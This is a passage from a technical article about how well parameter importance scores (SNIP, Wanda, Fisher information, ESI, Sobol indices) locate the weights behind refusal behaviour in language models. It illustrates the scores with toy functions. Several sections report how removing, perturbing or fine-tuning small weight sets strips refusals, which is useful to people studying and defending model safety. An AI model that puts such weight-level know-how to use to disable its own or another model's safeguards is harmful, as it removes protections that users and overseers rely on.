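# How reliable parameter importance scores are for locating safety behavior in neural networks

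## What an importance score claims about safety

A parameter importance score estimates how much a neural network's behavior depends on a particular weight or group of weights. Several common scores come from work on shrinking networks by deleting the weights that matter least. Researchers have since used the same scores to study safety in language models, looking for the weights that make a chatbot refuse harmful requests, such as one for a plan to commit fraud.

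A language model takes in text, passes it through a long series of number tables (the weight matrices), and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A weight, or parameter, is one number in one of those tables. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that many of these studies use, has about seven billion. Training sets the weights by adjusting them, over and over, to lower a loss, which is a number for how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples. For a prompt paired with a response, the usual loss is

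L = −log p(response | prompt).

A response to which the model gives probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At probability 0.01 the loss is 4.6.

Developers first train a base model, then tune it to follow instructions and to be safe, and users may then adapt it to their own tasks. The stages after the base model are called fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, starting from the previous stage's weights. Safety tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. But Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that later fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even when the new data is harmless.

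### Why anyone looks for safety weights

One reason to look for safety weights is to explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that this would be less surprising if very few weights served safety and nothing else. They found such a group in the Llama-2 chat models, about 3% of the weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a similar explanation based on a different experiment, which transplanted blocks of weights. Refusal transferred mostly with the MLPs (the part of each layer that processes every position in the text separately), especially those in layers 8 to 11.

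Others want to protect the weights they find. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes methods that protect critical weights, or critical directions of change, while the rest of the model learns a new task. The simplest method, freezing, keeps the chosen weights fixed during fine-tuning.

The remaining motive is to judge how fragile a model is. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) searches models small enough to run on a user's device for individual weights whose loss would damage refusals far more than ordinary performance. Wei and colleagues suggest that the size of the safety-critical set could also measure brittleness.

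### Five choices behind every score

The claim that a weight matters for safety is incomplete without five choices, all of which two careful teams can make differently: how to measure safety, which prompts and responses to measure it on, what change to the weight to consider, which trained model to start from, and how to combine the results over many prompts.

Studies measure safety in different ways. Wei and colleagues use the loss on refusals, so a weight matters if changing it would make the model's refusals more or less probable. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider this too indirect. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, they let the model write its own answers to harmful prompts and use a second model, the judge, to estimate the probability that each answer is safe. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*,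 Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that accept images as well as text. They add up the probabilities of the opening tokens of 17 stock refusal phrases.

A judge model and a keyword count can give different estimates of how much refusals fall. Li, Zhang and colleagues silenced the neurons that their method had found and measured the fall both ways. Across models, the judge's figure ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 times the keyword figure. At the low end, a model mostly lost its stock phrases but kept refusing in other words. The weights that produce "I cannot" may therefore not be the ones that determine whether a model refuses.

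**The scoring dataset.** Wei and colleagues paired 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They made two versions, one with the whole refusal and one with only its opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". Even with the same prompts, then, researchers must choose which words of the refusal to score. The datasets are also small. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares methods, one of which uses 128 examples to represent all possible harmful requests.

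To score a weight's importance, a researcher might ask what happens if the weight is removed, shifted slightly, or varied widely along with many others. Removal, or ablation, usually means setting the weight to zero. For a small shift, the relevant quantity is the slope of the safety measure at the trained weights. Scores based on the trained weights in this way are local. Global scores come from varying many weights over a stated range and dividing the resulting variation in the output among those weights.

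Qi and colleagues observe that a score based on the slope alone treats all weights as though they would move equally far, because the effect of a small change is roughly the slope times the size of the change. Multiplying the slope by the weight's own value suits removal, since removing a weight of 0.2 means moving it by 0.2. Qi and colleagues instead multiply by a standard deviation, as an estimate of how far fine-tuning would move the weight. When they added random noise to the top 1% of weights by this score in Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers) rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. The rate reached at most 37.6% with any of four rival scores, and 15.6% with randomly chosen weights. The choice of score plainly matters, but the test doesn't treat all the scores alike, because it adds noise while some of the rivals estimate the effect of removal.

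Even removing a neuron is ambiguous, because some value has to replace its output. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the neuron's average value on harmless queries instead of zero, because a zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use and cause damage unrelated to safety.

An importance score is specific to one trained model's weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training differ in which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeed against them, so applying one model's scores to another is risky. Scores can also change when only a few neurons in the same model are silenced. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li, Zhang and colleagues found 76 safety neurons. They silenced those, repeated the whole search and found 22 more, then another 7 in a third round. The later neurons were already in the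 network, but they passed the test only after the earlier ones were silenced. Across ten models, the first search found between 38% and 78% of the eventual total.

Suppose a weight pushes the model towards refusal on questions about drugs and, just as strongly, towards compliance on questions about fraud. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value of the effect on each example and then average, which would give this weight a high score. Qi and colleagues average first and then take the absolute value, so the two effects cancel and the weight scores zero. Both methods are valid, but Wei and colleagues' finds weights that matter to individual answers, while Qi and colleagues' finds weights that shift the overall level of safety.

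### From scores to a safety-critical set

Once every weight has a score, researchers sort the weights, choose a cut-off, and keep those above it. The result is a safety-critical set, or in many papers a "safety region". Methods differ considerably in their selection rules and in the unit they score. The table includes two methods, SafeNeuron and NLSR, that Li, Su and colleagues describe and test.

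| Method | Unit with a score | Rule for entering the set |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP and Wanda, as used by Wei and colleagues | Single weight | Top q% of its matrix row for safety, minus the top p% for utility |
| Expected Safety Impact, from Qi and colleagues | Single weight | Top k%, for example 1% |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a matrix | Top 1,000 or 2,000 in its matrix, consistently across harmful queries |
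| NLSR | Weight in a LoRA update (a small add-on for cheap fine-tuning) | Top 20% by magnitude |
| Iterative search by Li, Zhang and colleagues | Neuron | Passes a statistical test against 300 control neurons |

Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight, but below it always means a whole row or column of a weight matrix.

The subtraction in the first row of the table removes weights that score highly on both refusals and ordinary tasks. A model needs some weights to process a request for help with fraud before refusing it, and those weights also serve harmless tasks. Wei and colleagues therefore score every weight twice, once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions (the utility dataset). In a matrix row of 4,000 weights, a 5% cut-off on both sides selects 200 weights for safety and 200 for utility. If 120 are on both lists, 80 safety weights remain, or 2% of the row. *How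 Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* uses the same method.

A percentage cut-off always selects some parameters, even if the scores are random, so the existence of a safety-critical set is no evidence that safety is concentrated anywhere. Ranking within rows adds another artefact, because every row supplies the same share of candidates before the subtraction, including rows that have little to do with refusal. The statistical test in the last row of the table, by contrast, can find no neurons. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran it on harmful images instead of harmful text, it confirmed between zero and nine neurons per model. It confirmed none in Gemma-4-31B, which refused more than 90% of the queries.

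Kim and colleagues doubt that single weights are the right unit to score. They think safety information is spread across many weights and becomes compact only after a change of coordinates, in which each new "weight" is a combination of old ones, so they compute scores after that change. The network computes the same function in both coordinate systems, but the list of important items is different.

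### Three claims about the set

Papers that present a safety-critical set tend to imply several things about it at once. Li, Su and colleagues separate them into three criteria.

An importance score is *reliable* if changing the weights it selects changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. The change could be removing the weights, rescaling them, or freezing them during harmful fine-tuning, and these are not interchangeable. If removing the weights destroys refusals, those weights were necessary for refusal. Freezing them still may not be enough to preserve refusals, and Wei and colleagues found that it mostly wasn't.

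*Locality* means that the change that removes safety leaves the model's other abilities intact. Removing a set of weights can easily eliminate safety without being local, because a model too damaged to write sensible text will also fail to refuse. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without first excluding those that also scored high for general ability, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost its safety completely, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also dropped from 0.58 to about 0.35.

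*Convergent identifiability* requires that other safety datasets, even ones about quite different kinds of harm, lead to the same set. Li, Su and colleagues note that earlier work had partly checked the first two criteria but not this one, and their own tests found only low to moderate overlap. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) ran a narrower check on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. It split one pool of synthetic prompts into five parts and located the 16 most important heads from each. The overlap was 0.778, equivalent to two lists of 16 sharing 14 heads. That is high, but all five parts came from the same generator, so the check tests for sampling noise and gives little evidence about whether the same heads would be found if the subject matter changed.

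How much the third criterion matters depends on what the scores are used for. To show that a model is fragile, it is enough to find one small set of weights whose removal breaks refusals and leaves the model's other behavior intact. Finding a second such set with a different dataset would only add another weak point. Protecting a model is more demanding, because anyone who freezes a set found with one dataset relies on it to cover harmful requests that the dataset didn't contain. The claim that safety is located in particular weights also becomes doubtful if scores from another dataset point to different weights.

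### Two toy functions

Two very small functions can be used to test a score against a known right answer. Each has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1 after training. The output f is the strength of refusal, from 0 (the model complies) to 1 (it refuses firmly).

The redundant pair is f = a + b − ab. Either weight alone is enough for a full refusal, as if the model had two separate checks that could each block a harmful request.

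In the serial pair, f = ab, both weights are necessary. For example, one might help recognize that a request is harmful, and the other might turn that recognition into a refusal.

| a | b | Redundant pair, f = a + b − ab | Serial pair, f = ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the trained values the two functions are indistinguishable from outside, since both refuse at full strength.

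Both pairs have counterparts in work on circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular tasks. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) break circuits down into OR gates, which behave like the redundant pair, AND gates, which behave like the serial pair, and ADDER gates, whose inputs sum. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that were all necessary.

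Search methods have had trouble with OR gates for years. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built an OR gate into a tiny transformer, with two attention heads as its inputs, and none of the three search methods it tested identified both heads. Repeated searches also return different circuits, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OR gates.

Redundancy complicates convergent identifiability. Given a redundant pair of weights, a and b, one analysis could select a and another could select b. Their overlap would be zero, even though each had found a weight that can sustain refusal by itself. Low overlap between datasets could therefore mean either that the scores are noisy or that the model has redundant components. Li, Su and colleagues raise the second possibility for their own results, suggesting that other neurons may take over the function of a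 frozen region. The backup neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B show that language models can contain such redundancy.

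## Computing local scores from gradients, Fisher information and activations

The most direct way to score a weight is to set it to zero, run the scoring dataset through the network again and measure how much the loss changes. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, that means about seven billion runs through the dataset, one per weight. Local scores instead estimate the result of this or a related experiment from measurements on the unmodified network. They differ in which change they estimate and in what they ignore to reduce computation.

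Most of them rest on a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's values near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. If each weight wᵢ moves by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

The slope of the loss as weight i moves is gᵢ, and these slopes together form the gradient. The rate at which gᵢ changes as weight j moves is hᵢⱼ, and these rates form the Hessian matrix. Its diagonal entries, hᵢᵢ, measure the curvature of the loss as each weight moves alone, and its off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of weights interact.

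### Removing a weight, judged by the slope

Removing weight i means moving it by δᵢ = −wᵢ. If only the slope term matters, the loss then changes by −wᵢgᵢ. The SNIP score is the size of this estimate:

SNIP = |wᵢ gᵢ|.

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derives the weight-times-gradient score by multiplying each weight by a switch, set to 1 to keep the weight and 0 to remove it, and calculating how fast the loss changes as the switch begins to move from 1 toward 0. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every weight, because the backward pass computes all the slopes at once. The score accurately estimates the effect of removing a weight only if the slope stays roughly constant until the switch reaches 0.

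Lee and colleagues designed the SNIP score for untrained networks, so that they could prune before training. They warn that overly large weights can saturate a network's activations, so that they barely respond, and that the gradients then carry little information. They avoid this by choosing suitable starting weights, which someone applying SNIP to a finished, safety-tuned chatbot can't do.

Lee and colleagues compute their SNIP score by averaging the signed slopes over a batch and then taking the absolute value, so opposite effects cancel. Wei and colleagues also call their score SNIP, but they take the absolute values before averaging.

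One reason to prefer absolute values here is that signed slopes average out to zero for every weight when the scoring dataset consists of random samples from the model itself. This happens because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so a change that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. Wei and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals the model had written. To the extent that these were random samples, a signed average over many of them would have been mostly noise.

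### Removing a weight, judged by the curvature

Slopes have a more general weakness. Training stops near a minimum of the loss, where the average slope is close to zero, yet removing a weight there can still do a lot of damage. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, therefore built their score from the curvature. They assume that training has converged, so that the slope term vanishes, and that the loss is close to quadratic, so that nothing beyond the curvature matters. They also assume that deleting several weights does as much damage as the separate deletions added together, which removes the off-diagonal entries. For a single weight this leaves

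OBD = ½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ².

Calculating the Hessian's diagonal takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient, but the full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. Le Cun and colleagues' digit-recognition network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had some 6.5 million entries. For a network with seven billion weights, the number is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

In the network used to test Optimal Brain Damage, the summed scores predicted the rise in loss well until about 30% of the weights were deleted. Beyond that point they underestimated the rise, partly because the off-diagonal Hessian terms they omit had become more important. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept those terms and concluded that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

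### Removing a weight, judged by its layer's output

Wanda ignores the loss and looks at one layer at a time. A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Removing Wᵢⱼ changes that output by −Wᵢⱼxⱼ at every token. Squaring these changes, adding them up over all tokens and taking the square root gives

Wanda = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j. For a single weight and a single layer this is exact.

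Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced the Wanda score because a few inputs inside large language models are about 100 times as large as the rest. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 contributes 5 to the output, while a weight of 2 on an input of 0.5 contributes only 1, so pruning by weight size alone would delete the weight that contributes more. Wanda needs a forward pass over sample text but no gradients. Sun and colleagues describe it as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage, with each neuron's output in place of the training loss.

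The missing loss limits the score's use in safety research because nothing in the formula measures refusal. A weight scores highly if it changes its layer's output a lot, whether or not that output affects what the model refuses. Comparing weights only within a row reduces this problem somewhat. All the weights in a row feed the same output, so their contributions affect later layers in roughly the same way. Sun and colleagues adopted this comparison because it pruned language models better than comparing weights across a whole layer, not to address this problem. They found no similar advantage in image classifiers.

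Wei and colleagues make Wanda specific to refusals by using only the inputs at response tokens and then subtracting the weights that also rank highly on ordinary instructions. Because a weight has the same magnitude on both datasets, the ratio of its safety score to its utility score equals the ratio of the two input norms, which is the same for every weight that multiplies input j. With Wanda, the subtraction therefore tends to pick out inputs that are unusually active during refusals, along with whichever weights multiply them.

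### Shifting a weight: Fisher information

The Fisher information answers a broader question: how much do the model's output probabilities change, in any respect, when the weights shift slightly? The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For small shifts,

KL(before, after) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

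This expansion has no slope term. The divergence is zero when nothing has moved and can never be negative, so the trained weights always sit at its minimum, even if they are not at a minimum of the loss. The matrix F is the Fisher information, and its diagonal entries are

Fᵢᵢ = average of (∂ log p(response | prompt) / ∂wᵢ)²,

where the average runs over the prompts and over responses that the model itself generates.

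Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind used these entries as importance scores in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). The paper introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for teaching a network a new task without erasing an old one. EWC adds a penalty to the new task's loss,

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task and λ sets the overall strength. Moving a weight with a large Fᵢᵢ is expensive, so training tends to change other weights instead. Fᵢᵢ compares equally small shifts in all weights. The matching estimate for removal is ½ Fᵢᵢ wᵢ², so a very small weight can have a high Fisher score and still be harmless to delete.

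In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) connect the expansion to safety. They measure a skill such as refusal by the average log-probability of ideal responses. They assume that the model gives every such response exactly the right probability before further fine-tuning. Under that assumption, the skill lost in fine-tuning equals the KL divergence on that skill's prompts, and the Fisher matrix predicts this loss for small shifts.

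Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealized, but it is needed because without it, the Fisher information measures change of any kind. A model that starts refusing in new words, or more firmly, may have changed as much by this measure as one that has started to comply.

### True and empirical Fisher

Many implementations compute the empirical Fisher, which uses the responses in the dataset instead of responses generated by the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the Fisher information, because the dataset's responses do not come from the model's own distribution.

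The empirical Fisher and the true Fisher differ more as the model fits its data better. Kunstner and colleagues show this for regression, where the model predicts a number with some error r. The empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by r², which the true Fisher does not do. An error of 0.1 therefore reduces the contribution to 1% of its size, and a perfect fit reduces it to zero. The true Fisher instead approaches the Hessian, as a measure of curvature should. Martens had already called the empirical Fisher considerably less useful for this purpose in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014).

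Kunstner and colleagues dispute the defense that the empirical Fisher coincides with the true Fisher once a model fits well. They say this holds only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its size, and they think large neural networks are unlikely to meet both conditions. Sampling one response per prompt from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. Using a dataset of refusals that the model wrote itself comes close to this, while using refusals written by people or another model gives the empirical Fisher.

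It is often hard to tell which version of the Fisher a study used. The original EWC paper did not say which, but *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) reports that it was the true Fisher. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) tests how much the choice matters by running EWC with five versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, split into five tasks that the network learned in turn.

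| How to compute the Fisher | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, over all possible labels | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exactly, on 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical (the dataset's labels) | 83.3% | 817 |
| Empirical, summing 128 slopes before squaring | 83.4% | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 |

The version that sums gradients before squaring them lets gradients with opposite signs cancel, just as signed averaging does. Van de Ven thinks this version is probably the most common, because standard software returns only the summed gradients of a batch. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes a substitute that needs even less computation because it reuses the running record of squared gradients that some optimizers already keep during training. In EWC, this substitute did significantly better than treating all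 weights as equally important.

The crude versions do nearly as well as the exact one in these results, but EWC is a forgiving test because tuning λ can compensate for scores that are uniformly too small. Van de Ven tuned λ separately for each version, and on an easier benchmark the best λ for the summed version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Tuning can't correct a wrong ranking, though, and a safety-critical set depends entirely on the ranking. The exact method is also infeasible for language models because it would need a separate gradient for every possible response, so sampling is the practical choice.

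### Replacing the loss with a safety score

The Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of Qi and colleagues goes back to the slope but changes what it is the slope of. Let S be the average safety of the model's own answers to harmful prompts, as a judge model rates them. To first order, S changes by Σᵢ (∂S/∂wᵢ)δᵢ. Qi and colleagues put the standard deviation of the weight, written sd(wᵢ) here, in the place of the unknown shift δᵢ:

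ESI = |sd(wᵢ) × ∂S/∂wᵢ|.

They find the loss too indirect. It tracks the probability of one particular refusal, so if a model comes to prefer "I won't assist" to "I can't help with that", the loss on the second sentence rises even though the model is as safe as before. S should stay the same if the judge treats the two refusals alike. S also works for models that rarely refuse, because it doesn't require any initial refusals.

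ESI is difficult to calculate because a language model picks its words one at a time, and a choice between words has no gradient. Qi and colleagues replace each chosen word with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary (the Gumbel-Softmax method), feed the blend to the judge, and calculate gradients back through both models. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so a conversion table matches the tokens that are identical in both and drops the rest. Of the scores discussed here, ESI takes the most computation as a result. Replacing the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, with GPTFuzz barely changed the results.

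Qi and colleagues chose the standard deviation because weights in different modules and layers have different spreads. But each weight in a trained model has only one value, so the standard deviation must be computed over a group of weights, and they do not specify which group.

If the standard deviation is computed over the weight's whole matrix, every weight in that matrix gets the same factor. The ranking within the matrix then depends only on the gradient, and the standard deviation affects only how many of the top 1% come from each matrix. Since the weights in a matrix usually average about zero, their standard deviation is close to their typical size. ESI then resembles SNIP, but it uses a safety score instead of a loss and the typical size of weights in the matrix instead of each weight's own size. ESI also assumes that the standard deviation predicts how far fine-tuning will move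 a weight, but the standard deviation only measures the spread of the weights' current values.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | abs(w × slope of loss) | How much does the loss change if the weight goes to zero along a straight line? | Forward and backward pass; one per example if absolute values come first |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ × curvature × w² | How much does the loss rise on removal, starting from a minimum? | About the same as a gradient |
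| Wanda | abs(w) × norm of its input | How much does this layer's output change on removal? | Forward pass only |
| Diagonal Fisher | average squared slope of log-probability | How much do the output probabilities change after a small shift? | Forward and backward pass per sampled response |
| ESI | abs(sd(w) × slope of judged safety) | How much does judged safety change after a shift of typical size? | Generating answers, then a backward pass through judge and model |

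### The scores on the toy functions

In the redundant pair, where f = a + b − ab, the slope for a is 1 − b and the slope for b is 1 − a. Both are zero at the trained values a = b = 1. In the serial pair, where f = ab, the slope for a is b and the slope for b is a, so both are 1 at these values.

The Fisher information needs probabilities. Let the model refuse with probability p = σ(k(f − ½)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability and k sets how decisive the model is. With f = 1 and k = 4, p is 0.88. There are two possible responses. The log-probability of refusing has slope k(1 − p) in f, and that of complying has slope −kp. Squaring both and weighting them by how often each response occurs gives

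p × k²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × k²p² = k²p(1 − p).

Multiplying by the squared slope of f with respect to a weight gives that weight's diagonal Fisher entry. For Wanda, we assume each weight's input is 1.

| For each weight, at a = b = 1 | Redundant pair | Serial pair |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of f | 0 | 1 |
| Weight × slope | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal Fisher, k = 4 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Wanda | 1 | 1 |
| Actual fall in f after removing this weight | 0 | 1 |
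| Actual fall in f after removing both weights | 1 | 1 |

The zero scores for the redundant pair are correct for each weight individually, since removing either one alone has no effect. But removing both eliminates refusal, and their scores are the same as those of two weights with no connection to refusal.

The full second-order expansion of f does detect the pair. The off-diagonal entry of its Hessian is −1, which correctly predicts a fall of 1 when both weights are set to zero. A score in the style of Optimal Brain Damage misses the pair because it uses only the diagonal entries, which are zero. The Fisher information misses it even as a full matrix, since it consists of products of slopes and all the slopes are zero. Wanda gives both weights a score of 1, but only because it uses no information from outside the layer. It would give the same score to a weight whose output had no effect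 on the rest of the network.

### When confident refusals look unimportant

Raising k makes the toy model more certain. Each weight in the serial pair should then matter more, because removing one turns a more certain refusal into more certain compliance. The table shows how the scores change with k when the response in the scoring dataset is a refusal.

| k | Probability of refusal | SNIP | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Actual rise in loss on removal |
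|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.48 | 1.68 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.067 | 0.66 | 0.0045 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 0.018 | 0.0000008 | 10 |

Every score falls as the actual effect grows, because the probability saturates. Near p = 1, small changes barely affect the probability, so its slope is close to zero, but removal is a large enough change to cross the steep part of the curve. The true Fisher falls much more slowly than the empirical Fisher. If the judge's safety score equals the probability of refusal, ESI's slope drops from 0.42 at k = 4 to 0.07 at k = 10.

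Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, derive the same effect for the last layer of a classifier. The slope for each class k contains the factor pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of that class and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the model is confident and right, this factor is close to zero for every class, so the importance of every weight in the layer is also close to zero. Their result concerns the empirical Fisher because they use the correct labels.

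*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that Fisher scores computed after its forecasting model had converged made the EWC penalty about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss, too small to have any effect. The team computed the scores earlier in training instead.

Saturation distorts the ranking of weights in a safety-critical set mainly when scores are averaged over prompts. On a single prompt with a yes-or-no outcome, it shrinks every weight's slope by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Over many prompts, the prompts that the model refuses most firmly contribute least to the average. A weight that supports firm refusals of fraud requests (k = 10, Fisher 0.66) can therefore rank below one that supports hesitant refusals of drug requests (k = 4, Fisher 1.68), even though removing either weight ends the refusals it supports.

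Tokens within a single response may also contribute unequally to the score. At the last layer, the gradient factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.7 for a token with probability 0.3. A SNIP score over a whole refusal could therefore reflect uncertain word choices more than the decision to refuse.

Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of the model's raw outputs before turning them into probabilities, but only when computing importance. In the toy example, this replaces the factor 1 − p with p, so the squared slope rises from 12.4 at k = 4 to 98.7 at k = 10. They report large improvements over ordinary EWC in image classification and in instruction tuning with images. Because the reversed score no longer approximates the KL divergence, its justification rests on these results, which don't establish that it works for refusals.

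Memory Aware Synapses, an older alternative, scores each weight by how sensitive the size of the model's raw outputs is to small changes in that weight. This avoids saturation, but it gives high importance to weights behind answers to which the model already assigns almost no probability.

### What the diagonal leaves out

Even with a good choice of k, the diagonal entries alone can give a wrong estimate of the effect of moving several weights together. For the serial pair, all four entries of the full Fisher matrix are equal (1.68 when k = 4). The weights can move the same distance in the direction (1, 1), where both rise, or in the direction (1, −1), where one rises and the other falls.

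| Direction of move | Cost from the diagonal | Cost from the full matrix | f after a step of 0.1 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.68 | 3.36 | 1.21 |
| (1, −1) | 1.68 | 0 | 0.99 |

The penalties are calculated as ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ for a change of one full unit in each weight; a change of 0.1 gives a penalty one hundredth as large. The full matrix correctly gives the second move almost no penalty, because the increase in one weight offsets the decrease in the other and f hardly changes. The diagonal omits this interaction, so a penalty based on it, such as EWC's, resists this harmless change. It also gives only half the correct penalty for lowering both weights together, which does weaken refusal.

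Springer and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by describing the sensitivity of directions instead of single weights. They use the leading eigenvectors of the full Fisher matrix, which are the directions in which a small step changes the outputs most. For the serial pair, the only direction with nonzero sensitivity is (1, 1), and both weights contribute to it equally.

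## Computing global scores from output variance

Slope-based scores miss the redundant pair because they use only the slopes at the trained weights. To compute a global score, a researcher creates many versions of the network with randomly changed weights, records the output of each, and works out how much of the variation in output comes from each weight.

The standard global scores are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They come from sensitivity analysis, the study of which uncertain inputs matter most to a simulation, such as a model of a river basin. Anything that varies as a unit is called a factor. In a neural network, a factor could be one weight or a group of weights.

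### Splitting the variance

The variance of an output f is its average squared distance from its mean. To find the part that is due to factor i alone, fix i at one value and average f over all the other factors. Then do the same for every other value of i. If the averages differ a lot, factor i matters by itself. Their variance is Vᵢ, and the first-order Sobol index is its share of the whole:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(f).

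For two factors, fix both i and j, average over the rest, and take the variance of those averages. Subtracting Vᵢ and Vⱼ leaves Vᵢⱼ, the part due to the interaction between i and j. Continuing with triples and larger sets splits the variance completely:

Var(f) = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d.

The total Sobol index Tᵢ is the share of all the terms that involve factor i, including its interactions. It can also be written without listing them. Hold every factor except i fixed, measure the variance of f as i varies, and average this over all settings of the other factors:

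Tᵢ = average of Var(f when only i varies) / Var(f).

First-order indices add up to at most 1, while total indices add up to at least 1 because an interaction between two factors counts toward both factors' total indices. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) explain that analysts use first-order indices to rank factors and total indices to find factors they can ignore. A total index near zero means that a factor hardly matters anywhere in the range studied, but a factor with a first-order index near zero may still act through interactions.

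### The toy functions over [0, 1]

Let a and b vary independently, with every value between 0 (removed) and 1 (trained) equally likely. The redundant pair can then be rewritten as

a + b − ab = ¾ + ½(a − ½) + ½(b − ½) − (a − ½)(b − ½).

The constant ¾ is the mean. A weight uniform on [0, 1] has variance 1/12, so the term for a alone has variance ¼ × 1/12 = 1/48, and so does the term for b. The product term has variance 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The three variances add up to 7/144, or about 0.049. Dividing each variance by this total gives the indices.

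| | Redundant pair, a + b − ab | Serial pair, ab |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Variance of output | 7/144 | 7/144 |
| First-order index of each weight | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Interaction | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Total index of each weight | 4/7 | 4/7 |

Both weights in the redundant pair now have clearly positive scores. But the serial pair has exactly the same ones. Its expansion is

ab = ¼ + ½(a − ½) + ½(b − ½) + (a − ½)(b − ½),

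which differs only in the constant and in the sign of the product term. A constant has no variance, and squaring removes the sign. The indices therefore show that a and b interact, but not whether each can back up the other or refusal needs both. For anyone deciding which weights to protect, that is a serious gap.

### The chosen range and the independence assumption

*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) describes the standard form of the method, in which the analyst chooses a probability distribution for the factors in advance and the factors vary independently. Both conditions affect what the indices mean.

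The input distribution can change the indices completely. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) gives exact indices for a test function that contains a product of two inputs. If only the product ab remains and the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the paper's formulas give each input a first-order index of 3/7 and a total index of 4/7, the same as in the serial pair. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the first-order indices are 0 and the total indices are 1. Because b averages zero, the average of ab is zero for any fixed a, and all the variance comes from the interaction.

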